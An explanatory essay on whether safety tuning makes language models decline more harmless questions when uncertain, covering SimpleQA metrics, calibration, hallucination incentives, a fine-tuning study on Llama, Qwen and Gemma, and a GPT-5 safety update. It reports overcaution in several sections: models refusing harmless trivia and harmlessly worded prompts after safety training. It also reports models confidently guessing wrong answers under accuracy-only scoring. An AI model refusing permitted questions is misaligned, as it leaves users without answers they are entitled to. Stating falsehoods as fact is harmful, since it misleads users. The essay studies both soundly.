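# Whether safety tuning changes a model's willingness to answer when uncertain

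## What it means to answer when uncertain, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word). Developers train one in two phases. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and it picks up grammar, style and many facts. *Post-training* is all the training after that, and it turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. *Safety tuning* is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. All of this training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. *Prompting* changes only the text the model receives, whether a user's question or the instructions a company places before it.

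A model is often unsure of the answer to a harmless question. It can give its best guess or say that it doesn't know. Safety tuning does not target this choice, but it extensively trains the model to decline requests, and that training might carry over. A model tuned to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions might also decline to answer questions about old football matches. If so, removing the tuning might make the model guess more often. It is also possible that the two behaviors are largely unrelated. Testing this requires a measurable definition of "more willing to answer", but several quite different changes in a model can look alike in its answers.

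### Two reasons to decline

In a *safety refusal*, a model declines to answer because the answer could do harm or break a policy. A chatbot asked how to make a bomb typically replies with some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives as its example of a hard refusal. In an *abstention*, the model declines because it doesn't know the answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its grading with a harmless question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup (Wout Weghorst), and one of its sample replies is "I don't know the answer to that question".

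Researchers do not always distinguish declining out of uncertainty from declining for safety. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer and lists three grounds for it: the question has no clear answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or answering would conflict with human values. Its formal scheme gives each ground a score between 0 and 1, and the system declines if any score is zero. This suits engineers who need a single decision, but it is a poor way to measure the effect of safety tuning on willingness to answer when uncertain. A combined refusal rate would rise whether the model declined more questions about poisons because they were dangerous or more questions about football because it did not know the answers. *Abstention* is therefore best used only for cases where the model declines because it does not know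 or the question has no clear answer.

The wording of a reply doesn't always show whether a model declined because it was uncertain or because it was following a safety policy. If a model answers "I can't help with that" when asked about the dose in a famous historical poisoning, it could be for either reason. To separate the two, an experimenter has to choose questions that no safety policy could plausibly cover.

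Safety tuning has also changed. Older refusal training taught models to comply with requests that looked harmless and refuse the rest. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, *safe completions*, which is based on the safety of the answer rather than the request. Yuan and colleagues describe two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the answers that get a high reward. One scoring model rates each answer's safety *s* and another rates its helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product *h* × *s*, so an unsafe answer gets nothing even if it is helpful, and a bare refusal gets little.

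To test safe-completion training, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. In head-to-head comparisons, they found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time (the rest were ties). "Safety tuning" can therefore refer to different kinds of training with different effects. If safety-tuned models decline trivia questions because they have practiced declining, safe-completion training should cause less of this, since it rewards declining less. The OpenAI comparison didn't test this, because its prompts came from safety-related ChatGPT traffic and not from trivia questions.

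### Counting answers

The benchmark behind the football question is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single agreed answer. Wei and colleagues made it hard on purpose. The people writing it kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models' responses to it was wrong. An automatic grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and two quantities follow from the counts:

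- *Answer rate* = (correct + incorrect) ÷ all questions.
- *Accuracy when answering* = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect).

Overall accuracy, the figure most leaderboards show, is the share of all questions that a model gets right. It equals the share of questions the model answers multiplied by its accuracy on those questions, so it can stay the same even when these two quantities change a lot in opposite directions.

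Under one grading rule, a reply that names the wrong player and adds "but I am not totally sure" counts as incorrect. A hedged reply still counts as an answer rather than an abstention, so safety tuning that only added disclaimers to a model's replies would not change its answer rate.

Models differed widely in the 2024 results. GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and got about 38% of those right. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% and got 44.5% of those right, though its overall accuracy was lower, at 28.9%. Declining often is not always a sign of good judgement. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, declined three questions in four and got only 20.6% of the rest right.

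The simplest way to explain a model's answer rate is an *answering threshold*, a level of confidence above which the model answers and below which it abstains. The idea is useful even if the network contains no literal threshold, because it makes predictions. The main one is that the model should decline the questions it would be most likely to get wrong. Testing this requires a way to measure the model's confidence.

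### Three readings of confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods of estimating confidence into three families, and nearly all research on the subject uses one of these families.

*Token probability* is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. A researcher can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, usually by taking their geometric mean (the *n*-th root of the product over *n* tokens), so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. The score measures how likely the wording is, so a false answer can score high if it is worded naturally. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false claim in which every word follows naturally from the last. The probabilities may also be unavailable for closed commercial models.

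*Stated confidence* is the number a model gives when a prompt asks for its best guess and the chance that the guess is right. This method works with any chatbot, but when Xiong and colleagues tested early models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, the numbers mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were well above the models' real accuracy. Because the prompt asks for a guess, it cannot also measure how often the model would have answered without that request. When a model declines anyway, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the number is almost always near zero, so it adds little to the words "I don't know."

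*Agreement across repeated samples* needs no number from the model at all. The researcher asks the same question *M* times, with some randomness switched on, and takes the share of replies that match the answer under test:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

Here $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer under test, $\hat{Y}_i$ is the *i*-th sampled reply, and the indicator equals 1 when the two match. Wei and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that, for every model they tried, answers that recurred more often were more likely to be right. The method takes a lot of compute, and a mistake that the model repeats every time looks like certainty. Researchers must also decide how to count samples in which the model abstains. If they leave these out, a model that answers once and abstains 99 times appears perfectly confident.

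### Discrimination and calibration

Whatever the reading, a confidence score can be good or bad in two separate ways.

*Discrimination* is how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

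*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it for image and text classifiers, and later work on language models took the definition over. Given 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. To reduce this to one number, a researcher sorts the answers into *M* bins by confidence and computes the *expected calibration error*:

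$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf is the bin's average confidence. The formula averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A score of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

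A model can do well on calibration error or AUROC without doing well on the other. For example, a model that attaches 57% confidence to every answer and gets 57% of them right has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so the score is useless for deciding which questions to decline. Low calibration error also doesn't mean few falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. In practice, Xiong and colleagues found that better prompts cut the calibration error of stated confidence a good deal, but telling right answers from wrong ones stayed hard.

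Both measures also depend on how they are taken, enough to be a concern when comparing models. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They held each answer fixed and measured its token probability after different pieces of preceding text. After the bare question, the average was 0.149 and the AUROC 0.568. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the average was 0.732 and the AUROC 0.757. Stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.702, therefore looked better than token probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt, even though the answers were identical. The effect was weaker in the models' base versions, which had no post-training. This complicates comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, where researchers would want the measure to behave the same way in both.

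### One hundred questions

In an invented example, a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions. It is 90% sure of its answer on 40 of them, 50% sure on 30 and 20% sure on the other 30. If it answers everything, it gets 36 + 15 + 6 = 57 right. Its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.82.

Suppose the model's answering threshold rises to 40%. It declines the 30 hardest questions and gets 51 of the remaining 70 right, or 73%. Overall accuracy falls by six points because six of the guesses it no longer makes would have been right, but the model also gives 24 fewer wrong answers. Suppose instead that it declines 30 questions at random. It still answers 70, but gets only about 40 of them right, or 57%, the same rate as before. The answer rate is the same in both cases, but accuracy when answering distinguishes them.

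Safety tuning could produce either result, and the same 100 questions can illustrate three more.

| What changes | Questions answered | Right | Accuracy when answering | Right if made to answer all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the model answers everything | 100 | 57 | 57% | 57 |
| The threshold rises to 40% | 70 | 51 | 73% | 57 |
| The model declines 30 questions at random | 70 | 40 | 57% | 57 |
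| The threshold is 40%, but the model mixes up half of its middling and hard questions | 70 | 46 or 47 | 66% | 57 |
| The threshold is 10%, but every confidence score sinks by 15 points | 70 | 51 | 73% | 57 |
| The model forgets some of what it knew best | 100 | 49 | 49% | 49 |

*A moved threshold* would mean that safety tuning had made the model more cautious and left its judgement intact. Many users would welcome that.

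We would expect *indiscriminate declining* if the model learned to react to surface features unrelated to whether it knows the answer, such as an alarming word in a harmless question. Losing right answers this way has no offsetting benefit. Wen and colleagues, summarizing earlier fine-tuning work, note that too many safety instructions make models overly defensive.

*Worse discrimination* lands in between. In the fourth row, 15 of the questions that deserved 50% confidence now carry 20%, and 15 that deserved 20% now carry 50%. The model still declines 30, but often the wrong 30. (The muddle hurts calibration as well. The error goes from zero to 0.09.)

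*Worse calibration* is the troublesome case because it can look the same as a higher threshold. A model with a 10% threshold initially answers all 100 questions. If every confidence score falls by 15 points, from 90%, 50% and 20% to 75%, 35% and 5%, the model stops answering the hardest 30. A well-calibrated model would skip the same 30 questions if its threshold rose to 40%, so counting answers can't distinguish the two changes. The confidence scores can, because the calibration error is now 0.15 while the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, is unchanged.

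*Lost knowledge* is a possible side effect of any further training. In the last row, the model's accuracy on its 40 best questions falls from 90% to 70%. Requiring the model to answer every question, as in the final column, reveals this loss. A model that has only become less willing to answer still gets 57 right, while one that has lost knowledge gets fewer. A model that has lost knowledge may also abstain more if its confidence falls too, and that caution is appropriate.

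In one experiment with open models, adding safety examples raised abstention on trivia, but a higher abstention rate alone is consistent with almost any row below the first. Real models also fit more than one row at a time.

Researchers often compute AUROC only over the questions that a model answered. In this example, raising the threshold would then lower AUROC from 0.82 to 0.75, even though the model's confidence in each answer is unchanged. AUROC falls because the model no longer gives the answers it held with 20% confidence, which included the wrong answers that were easiest to spot. Unless both versions of a model have to answer the same questions, a drop in discrimination after safety tuning may reflect only a higher threshold.

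### Why models guess at all

Abstaining when unsure is useful, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training and testing discourage it. In this literature, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Kalai and colleagues published a developed version of the argument in *Nature* in April 2026.

Kalai and colleagues begin their account with pretraining, where a model can learn facts that follow patterns, like spelling, almost perfectly. Other facts, like birthdays, are arbitrary. A model that has learned the statistics of its text well will produce a date after "was born on" even if it never properly learned the right one. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of such errors is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday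 facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it is uncertain, but the scoring discourages this. When a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's summary gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and an abstention has none. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives even slight credit for admitting uncertainty. Its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a decent answer with factual errors. Developers use these scores to choose among models, data and methods, so over time they select for guessing.

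The remedy is to charge for wrong answers, and the price fixes the threshold. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Turn this around: to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, set the penalty at

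$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A 50% threshold needs a penalty of 1, a 75% threshold a penalty of 3, and a 90% threshold a penalty of 9.

With no penalty, the model of the 100 questions does best by answering all of them, for 57 points. With a penalty of 1, answering everything earns 57 − 43 = 14 points, while declining the hardest 30 earns 51 − 19 = 32. With a penalty of 3 the model should attempt only the 40 questions it is sure of, for 24 points; answering everything would leave it at −72. Nothing about the model's knowledge differs between these cases. The best policy depends on the price of an error, and Wei and colleagues had already suggested a penalty of this kind for SimpleQA in 2024. (Stating the price in the prompt is a way to shift the threshold without any training.)

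*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) extends the argument from evaluation to training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only a correct final answer and does not penalise guessing, which often damages calibration and produces more wrong answers in other subjects. The paper proposes having the model state its confidence and adding a Brier score penalty to the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and a model minimises it by reporting its true chance of being right.

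The algebra behind the incentive account is correct, but it describes what a score-maximiser would do, not how any particular model came to guess. The experiment in the *Nature* paper supports a narrower point, that accuracy-only scoring makes a useful technique look harmful. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered plain accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost a point. How much of the guessing in released models comes from accuracy-only scoring has not been measured.

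For the study of safety tuning, the account matters mainly because it identifies a confound. Rewarding right answers makes a model answer more often, while training it to refuse may make it answer less often. A released model has had both kinds of training, so comparing it with the pretrained model it came from shows only their combined effect.

### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

Comparing two small OpenAI models shows how much willingness to answer can change by itself. The SimpleQA figures come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025); the last column is calculated from the others.

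| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put the older o4-mini two points ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model declined to answer half of the questions but gave almost as many right answers. This is the pattern expected from a higher threshold for answering, since a copy of o4-mini that skipped half the questions at random would have got only about 12% right.

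A later run strengthens that reading. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the test for the *Nature* paper, the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right. When they added a line telling it that only correct answers would earn credit, abstentions fell to 1.5% and right answers rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. The model attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about six more right. Assuming it did no worse on the questions it had already been answering, it got around 9% of the previously declined questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to attempt, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

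This is not evidence that safety tuning caused the change, because the two models belong to different generations and differ in much besides how OpenAI taught them to handle harmful requests. OpenAI does not attribute the change to safety training either. To attribute such a shift to safety tuning, an experimenter has to take one model and change only its safety training.

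## Three open models before and after added safety examples

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this experiment for a different purpose in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wanted to compare a model's internal activations when it declines for safety with those when it declines for lack of knowledge, so they needed models that did both. They fine-tuned several versions of three open models (fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples) and chose the best version of each for their main study. An appendix reports how all the versions behaved. One version of each model was fine-tuned only on extra safety examples, so it can be compared with the model it started from.

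All three models declined far more harmless questions after the extra safety examples were added. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge quiz questions, Llama went from declining 17.2% of questions to 32.3%, Qwen from 24.5% to 40.0%, and Gemma from 12.2% to 41.9%. It is much less clear why this happened, or whether the models were right to decline the additional questions.

### How the experiment worked

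The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, freely downloadable models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Their developers had already post-trained all three, so the experiment measures the effect of adding safety examples to models that already refuse some requests.

The safety examples came from FalseReject, a dataset that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built to reduce needless refusals. It has about 15,000 training prompts on 44 sensitive topics, and every prompt sounds harmful but has a harmless reading. One language model writes the prompts and another checks whether they are really unsafe. A prompt is kept only if at least one model from a test pool refuses it. Each answer sets out the safe and unsafe readings, then responds to the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and closes with a word of caution. Because the answers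 avoid outright refusal, FalseReject is closer in spirit to OpenAI's safe completions than to older refusal training.

Son and colleagues updated every weight in each model over three epochs (passes through the data), with the same settings for every model. They don't report how many FalseReject examples they used or whether they mixed in ordinary instructions. Zhang and colleagues had used about nine general examples per FalseReject example.

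The two trivia tests were TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. GPT-5 helped classify each reply as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Its instructions counted "I don't know", policy refusals and replies with no usable answer as refusals, and any concrete attempt as an answer, even a guess. "Declined" here therefore covers safety refusals and rambling non-answers as well as abstentions.

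| Model and test | Declined | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 17.2% → 32.3% | 63.1% → 48.5% | 19.8% → 19.2% | 76.1% → 71.6% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 31.4% → 58.1% | 26.5% → 15.1% | 42.1% → 26.8% | 38.6% → 36.1% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 24.5% → 40.0% | 45.3% → 39.5% | 30.3% → 20.6% | 59.9% → 65.8% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 34.9% → 54.9% | 13.1% → 14.7% | 52.1% → 30.4% | 20.1% → 32.5% |
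| Gemma, TriviaQA | 12.2% → 41.9% | 68.2% → 45.5% | 19.6% → 12.6% | 77.7% → 78.3% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 39.8% → 53.0% | 26.3% → 18.6% | 33.9% → 28.4% | 43.7% → 39.5% |

The first three columns of figures come from Son and colleagues, rounded to one decimal place. The last column, which is not in their paper, is calculated from the first three, as are the differences and the comparisons with random declining below.

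The rise in declining is too big to be explained by which questions happened to be on the test. TriviaQA's development set has 11,313 questions, and the Natural Questions set has 3,610. If Son and colleagues used all of them, sampling error would be a percentage point or two. But the table gives a single result for each version, so we can't tell how much results would vary by chance between training runs.

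### Which answers disappeared

A useful baseline is declining at random, which doesn't change a model's accuracy on the questions it still answers. The original Llama was right on 76% of the TriviaQA questions it answered, so if it had withheld answers at random, about 76 of every 100 withheld would have been right.

Llama did worse than that. For every 100 TriviaQA questions, it answered about 15 fewer after tuning. Right answers fell by 14.6 and wrong answers by 0.6, so right answers made up 96% of the net loss. These are net figures because the table doesn't follow individual questions. Llama may have declined some questions it would have got right and some it would have got wrong, while also starting to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. In that case, it lost knowledge as well as declining more often, and the new wrong answers offset most of the wrong answers it stopped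 giving. A higher confidence threshold for answering can't explain the result by itself unless Llama tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. On Natural Questions, right answers made up 43% of the loss, slightly more than the 39% expected from random declining.

Qwen's results look much more like a higher threshold for answering. It gave 15.5 points fewer answers on TriviaQA, about the same drop as Llama's, but only 5.8 of those points were right answers. Declining at random would have removed 9.3 points of right answers. On Natural Questions, its wrong answers fell by 21.7 points and its right answers rose by 1.6. A higher threshold can only remove answers, so the small gain must come from something else, possibly chance. A user who wants to avoid errors would probably prefer the tuned Qwen.

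Gemma's new refusals were almost indiscriminate. It stopped answering about a third of the TriviaQA questions it had previously attempted, which left 45.5% of all questions answered correctly and 12.6% answered incorrectly. Dropping the same number at random would have left 45.1% and 12.9%. On Natural Questions, it did worse than chance. Correct answers made up 58% of the net loss in answers, but only 44% of its original answers.

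The same data and settings therefore produced three different patterns, which shared only the rise in declining. These matches are provisional. Son and colleagues did not report the models' confidence in their trivia answers, so Qwen's confidence may have fallen while its threshold stayed the same. They also did not make each version answer every question, which would have shown how many answers Llama had lost and how many it could still give but declined to.

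### Fewer refusals of alarming questions

Greater sensitivity to alarming words does not seem to explain the extra declining. On the 250 harmless XSTest prompts worded like harmful ones, refusals fell after safety tuning from 26.4% to 12.4% for Llama and from 35.3% to 20.4% for Qwen. Gemma's barely changed, from 82.8% to 79.6%. For Llama and Qwen, training on FalseReject reduced these refusals, as its makers intended, but it also made the models decline more quiz questions, most of which contain no alarming words.

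The style of the FalseReject answers may be part of the reason. They discuss possible readings and risks at length, and a model that picks up this habit may do the same with a quiz question and never commit to an answer. The limit of 256 tokens per reply could make this worse by cutting the reply off before the model reaches an answer. GPT-5 would have classified such replies as refusals. Alternatively, the model may have learned from the cautions to admit uncertainty and say "I don't know" more often. The paper prints no trivia replies from the safety-tuned versions, but reading a few hundred of the declined ones would probably show which explanation is right.

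Several of the safety figures are strange, so it would be unwise to rely much on the fall in XSTest refusals until someone has repeated the result. The original Gemma refused more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones (82.8% against 78%). The original Llama refused every harmful XSTest prompt but only 21% of the requests in AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful instructions. Qwen's original refusal rate on the harmless prompts, 35.25% before rounding, can't be a share of 250 prompts, since 88 refusals would be 35.2% and 89 would be 35.6%. According to the printed instructions, the judge for these two tests checked whether a reply gave usable help with something harmful, which is a poor way to spot refusals of harmless prompts. The trivia figures rest on a separate set of instructions, so these problems don't automatically apply to them.

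### The order of training

Son and colleagues also trained each model to decline questions it could not answer, using a method from *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The method first asks the model each question from TriviaQA's training set ten times. It then keeps the correct answer in the training data for questions the model does well on, and replaces the answer with "I don't know" for those it does badly on. To limit needless declining, the method favors questions the model does badly on where its replies disagree, and discards those it starts to get right after a short trial round of training.

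Son and colleagues combined this knowledge tuning with safety tuning in both orders. The table gives the share of questions declined, with TriviaQA first and Natural Questions second.

| Added training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% / 31.4% | 24.5% / 34.9% | 12.2% / 39.8% |
| Safety only | 32.3% / 58.1% | 40.0% / 54.9% | 41.9% / 53.0% |
| Knowledge only | 39.7% / 62.6% | 45.2% / 54.1% | 37.5% / 55.4% |
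| Knowledge, then safety | 30.5% / 41.4% | 43.6% / 54.4% | 23.7% / 59.3% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 49.5% / 81.5% | 43.6% / 73.9% | 44.9% / 74.8% |

Models generally declined far more questions when safety tuning came before knowledge tuning than when it came after. On Natural Questions, Llama declined 81.5% of the questions with safety tuning first and 41.4% with knowledge tuning first. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where the order made no difference. The gap was even wider on XSTest's harmless prompts, where the safety-first Llama refused 74.8% and the knowledge-first Llama 15.2%. The safety-first models also lost more general ability, so Son and colleagues used the knowledge-first versions in their main study. They suggest that safety tuning broadly suppresses answering before knowledge tuning can make the model selective about which questions it answers.

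A simpler explanation is that the last stage of training has the most influence. The original recipe of Zhu and colleagues uses four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer. If Son and colleagues kept that ratio, the safety-first models finished their training mostly on examples of declining, while the knowledge-first models finished on FalseReject's long, compliant answers. This probably accounts for much, but not all, of the difference. In five of the six comparisons, the safety-first models declined more than models that had only the knowledge tuning, so the earlier safety stage seems to have had some lasting effect.

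In the same table, adding safety tuning after knowledge tuning made all three models decline a smaller share of TriviaQA questions. Gemma's share fell from 37.5% to 23.7%, and its right answers rose from 53.3% to 67.5% with no increase in wrong ones. On Natural Questions, Llama declined far fewer questions, Qwen about the same number and Gemma slightly more. So the effect of FalseReject depends on what the model was like beforehand. It made the released models decline more trivia questions, but it often had the opposite effect on models that had just been trained to say "I don't know".

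### Whether any fine-tuning would do the same

Son and colleagues did not train a comparison version on a similar amount of harmless data, so it is unclear whether the safety content mattered at all. Any further training can damage a model, and these models show signs of damage. After safety tuning, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 14.5 points for Gemma, 5.5 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. Gemma also lost the most right answers on TriviaQA, followed by Llama and then Qwen. Llama dropped 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, though Qwen and Gemma improved on it.

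A lower MMLU score doesn't necessarily mean a model lost knowledge, because the table gives only overall accuracy, which could also fall if the model declined more questions. Small changes in training can also move MMLU by several points. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose training differed only in how 256 safety answers were written, and their MMLU scores ranged from 46.5% to 52.3%.

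FalseReject itself doesn't seem to harm general knowledge much. Zhang and colleagues trained five base models twice, once on general instructions alone and once with FalseReject examples added. MMLU scores changed by at most about two points in either direction, and Llama-3-8B gained 1.8. That comparison has the control that Son and colleagues' lacks, but it didn't include trivia questions or measure abstention. The damage in Son and colleagues' models may therefore come from how they used FalseReject, for example with too little other training data.

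Zhu and colleagues partly filled this gap by fine-tuning the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with the ordinary answers left in place. Under a prompt telling the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, the original model declined 25.3% of TriviaQA questions and the tuned model declined 6.9%. On Natural Questions, which the training hadn't covered, the share declined barely changed (30.3% before, 30.5% after), but right answers fell from 31.1% to 21.0%. (The shares declined are what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers in their table.) *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) similarly describes how ordinary fine-tuning often makes models invent answers to questions beyond their knowledge when they would previously have admitted uncertainty.

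Fine-tuning on harmless data can evidently make a model get fewer answers right without making it decline more. This makes it more likely that Llama's apparent loss of knowledge was a general side effect of training, and that the extra declining came from something particular to FalseReject. But Zhu and colleagues trained on short factual answers, which gives a model direct practice at answering trivia. A proper control would use harmless questions with answers as long and as cautious as FalseReject's. If training on these also made models decline more trivia questions, the cause would be the style of the answers, not their connection with safety.

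### Other safety data and other models

Results from FalseReject may not carry over to other kinds of safety tuning. Its answers avoid refusing, so training on conventional refusals could plausibly make models decline even more trivia questions, but this experiment doesn't show that. Small differences between safety datasets have had large effects elsewhere. When Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers that opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, it complied with 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Removing only the stock refusal raised this to 71%. In both cases, the model complied with only 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests. The choice of harmless training examples also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that pairing harmful requests with general-purpose instructions led models to refuse many harmless prompts, and that they refused far fewer when the harmless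 examples shared the harmful requests' wording.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most tightly controlled evidence that a few training examples can shift abstention. Luo and colleagues retrained four open models, each from the same starting point and with the training examples in the same order, changing only the answers in 2.5% of the data. They chose examples that a statistical estimate had linked to abstention. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made the models abstain on more unanswerable questions, while rewriting them as committed answers made the models abstain on fewer. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had little consistent effect. A small share of the data can therefore move abstention either way, provided the answers demonstrate the behavior. However, the rewritten answers expressed uncertainty and had nothing to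 do with safety, and the changes stayed concentrated on the targeted behavior. If safety examples are equally specific, a spillover onto trivia as large as Gemma's would be surprising.

The results also call for caution because the three models date from 2024 and have only 7 to 9 billion weights, and fine-tuning can easily disrupt a model that small. Today's leading models are far more capable and go through much longer post-training, during which developers can notice and correct a rise in how often a model needlessly declines to answer. We can't tell from the experiment whether safety tuning has this effect on them, or whether it did at some stage and later training removed it.

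No one appears to have replicated these results yet. Son and colleagues extended their activation analysis, but not the tuning comparison, to two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also compare declining to answer for safety with declining for lack of knowledge, but they alter the model's activations while it runs, not its weights. Repeating the tuning would take little compute by the field's standards, since Son and colleagues used two graphics processors. Even a few more training runs per model would show whether the differences between Llama, Qwen and Gemma are real or due to chance in a single run.

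## Declining across training stages and safety updates of released models

Son and colleagues' three models declined 15 to 30 percentage points more TriviaQA questions after one added round of safety examples. If large companies' safety training has the same side effect, a released model should decline noticeably more questions after its developer updates its safety behavior. OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT is a rough test, because OpenAI ran SimpleQA on the versions before and after it.

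### A safety update to ChatGPT

The update taught GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, to recognize distress, calm the conversation and guide people toward professional care, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated October 3 version with the August 15 version. The share of replies that broke no policy rose from 27% to 93% on a deliberately hard set of conversations showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% on another set about unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Ten of the other eleven content categories also improved, so the change in safety behavior extended well beyond distress.

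On SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. Both rates are shares of all questions, like those Kalai and colleagues gave for o4-mini, so the model declined the remaining 5% of questions before the change and 4% after it. The addendum describes the benchmark as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers", which suggests that the rates leave out declined questions, but in that case each pair would add up to 100%.

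OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives a third data point, for gpt-5-main, which is apparently the same model at launch. The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| August 15 | 46% | 49% | 5% | 48% |
| October 3 | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |

With 4,326 questions, the standard error is about 0.8 points for each of the right and wrong percentages, and about 1.1 points for the difference between two versions. The two-point fall in accuracy could therefore be chance, but the three-point rise in wrong answers probably isn't. OpenAI rounded its figures, so that rise could have been between two and four points before rounding. The percentage of questions declined has a smaller standard error because it is close to zero. Even allowing for rounding and chance, the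 update is unlikely to have raised abstention by more than about two points.

We also can't attribute the extra wrong answers to the new safety training. Between launch and August 15, before this update, wrong answers had already risen by two points and the share of questions the model declined had fallen by the same amount. Changes of that size seem normal between versions of this model. OpenAI doesn't list everything else that changed between August and October, and one update can easily include several changes.

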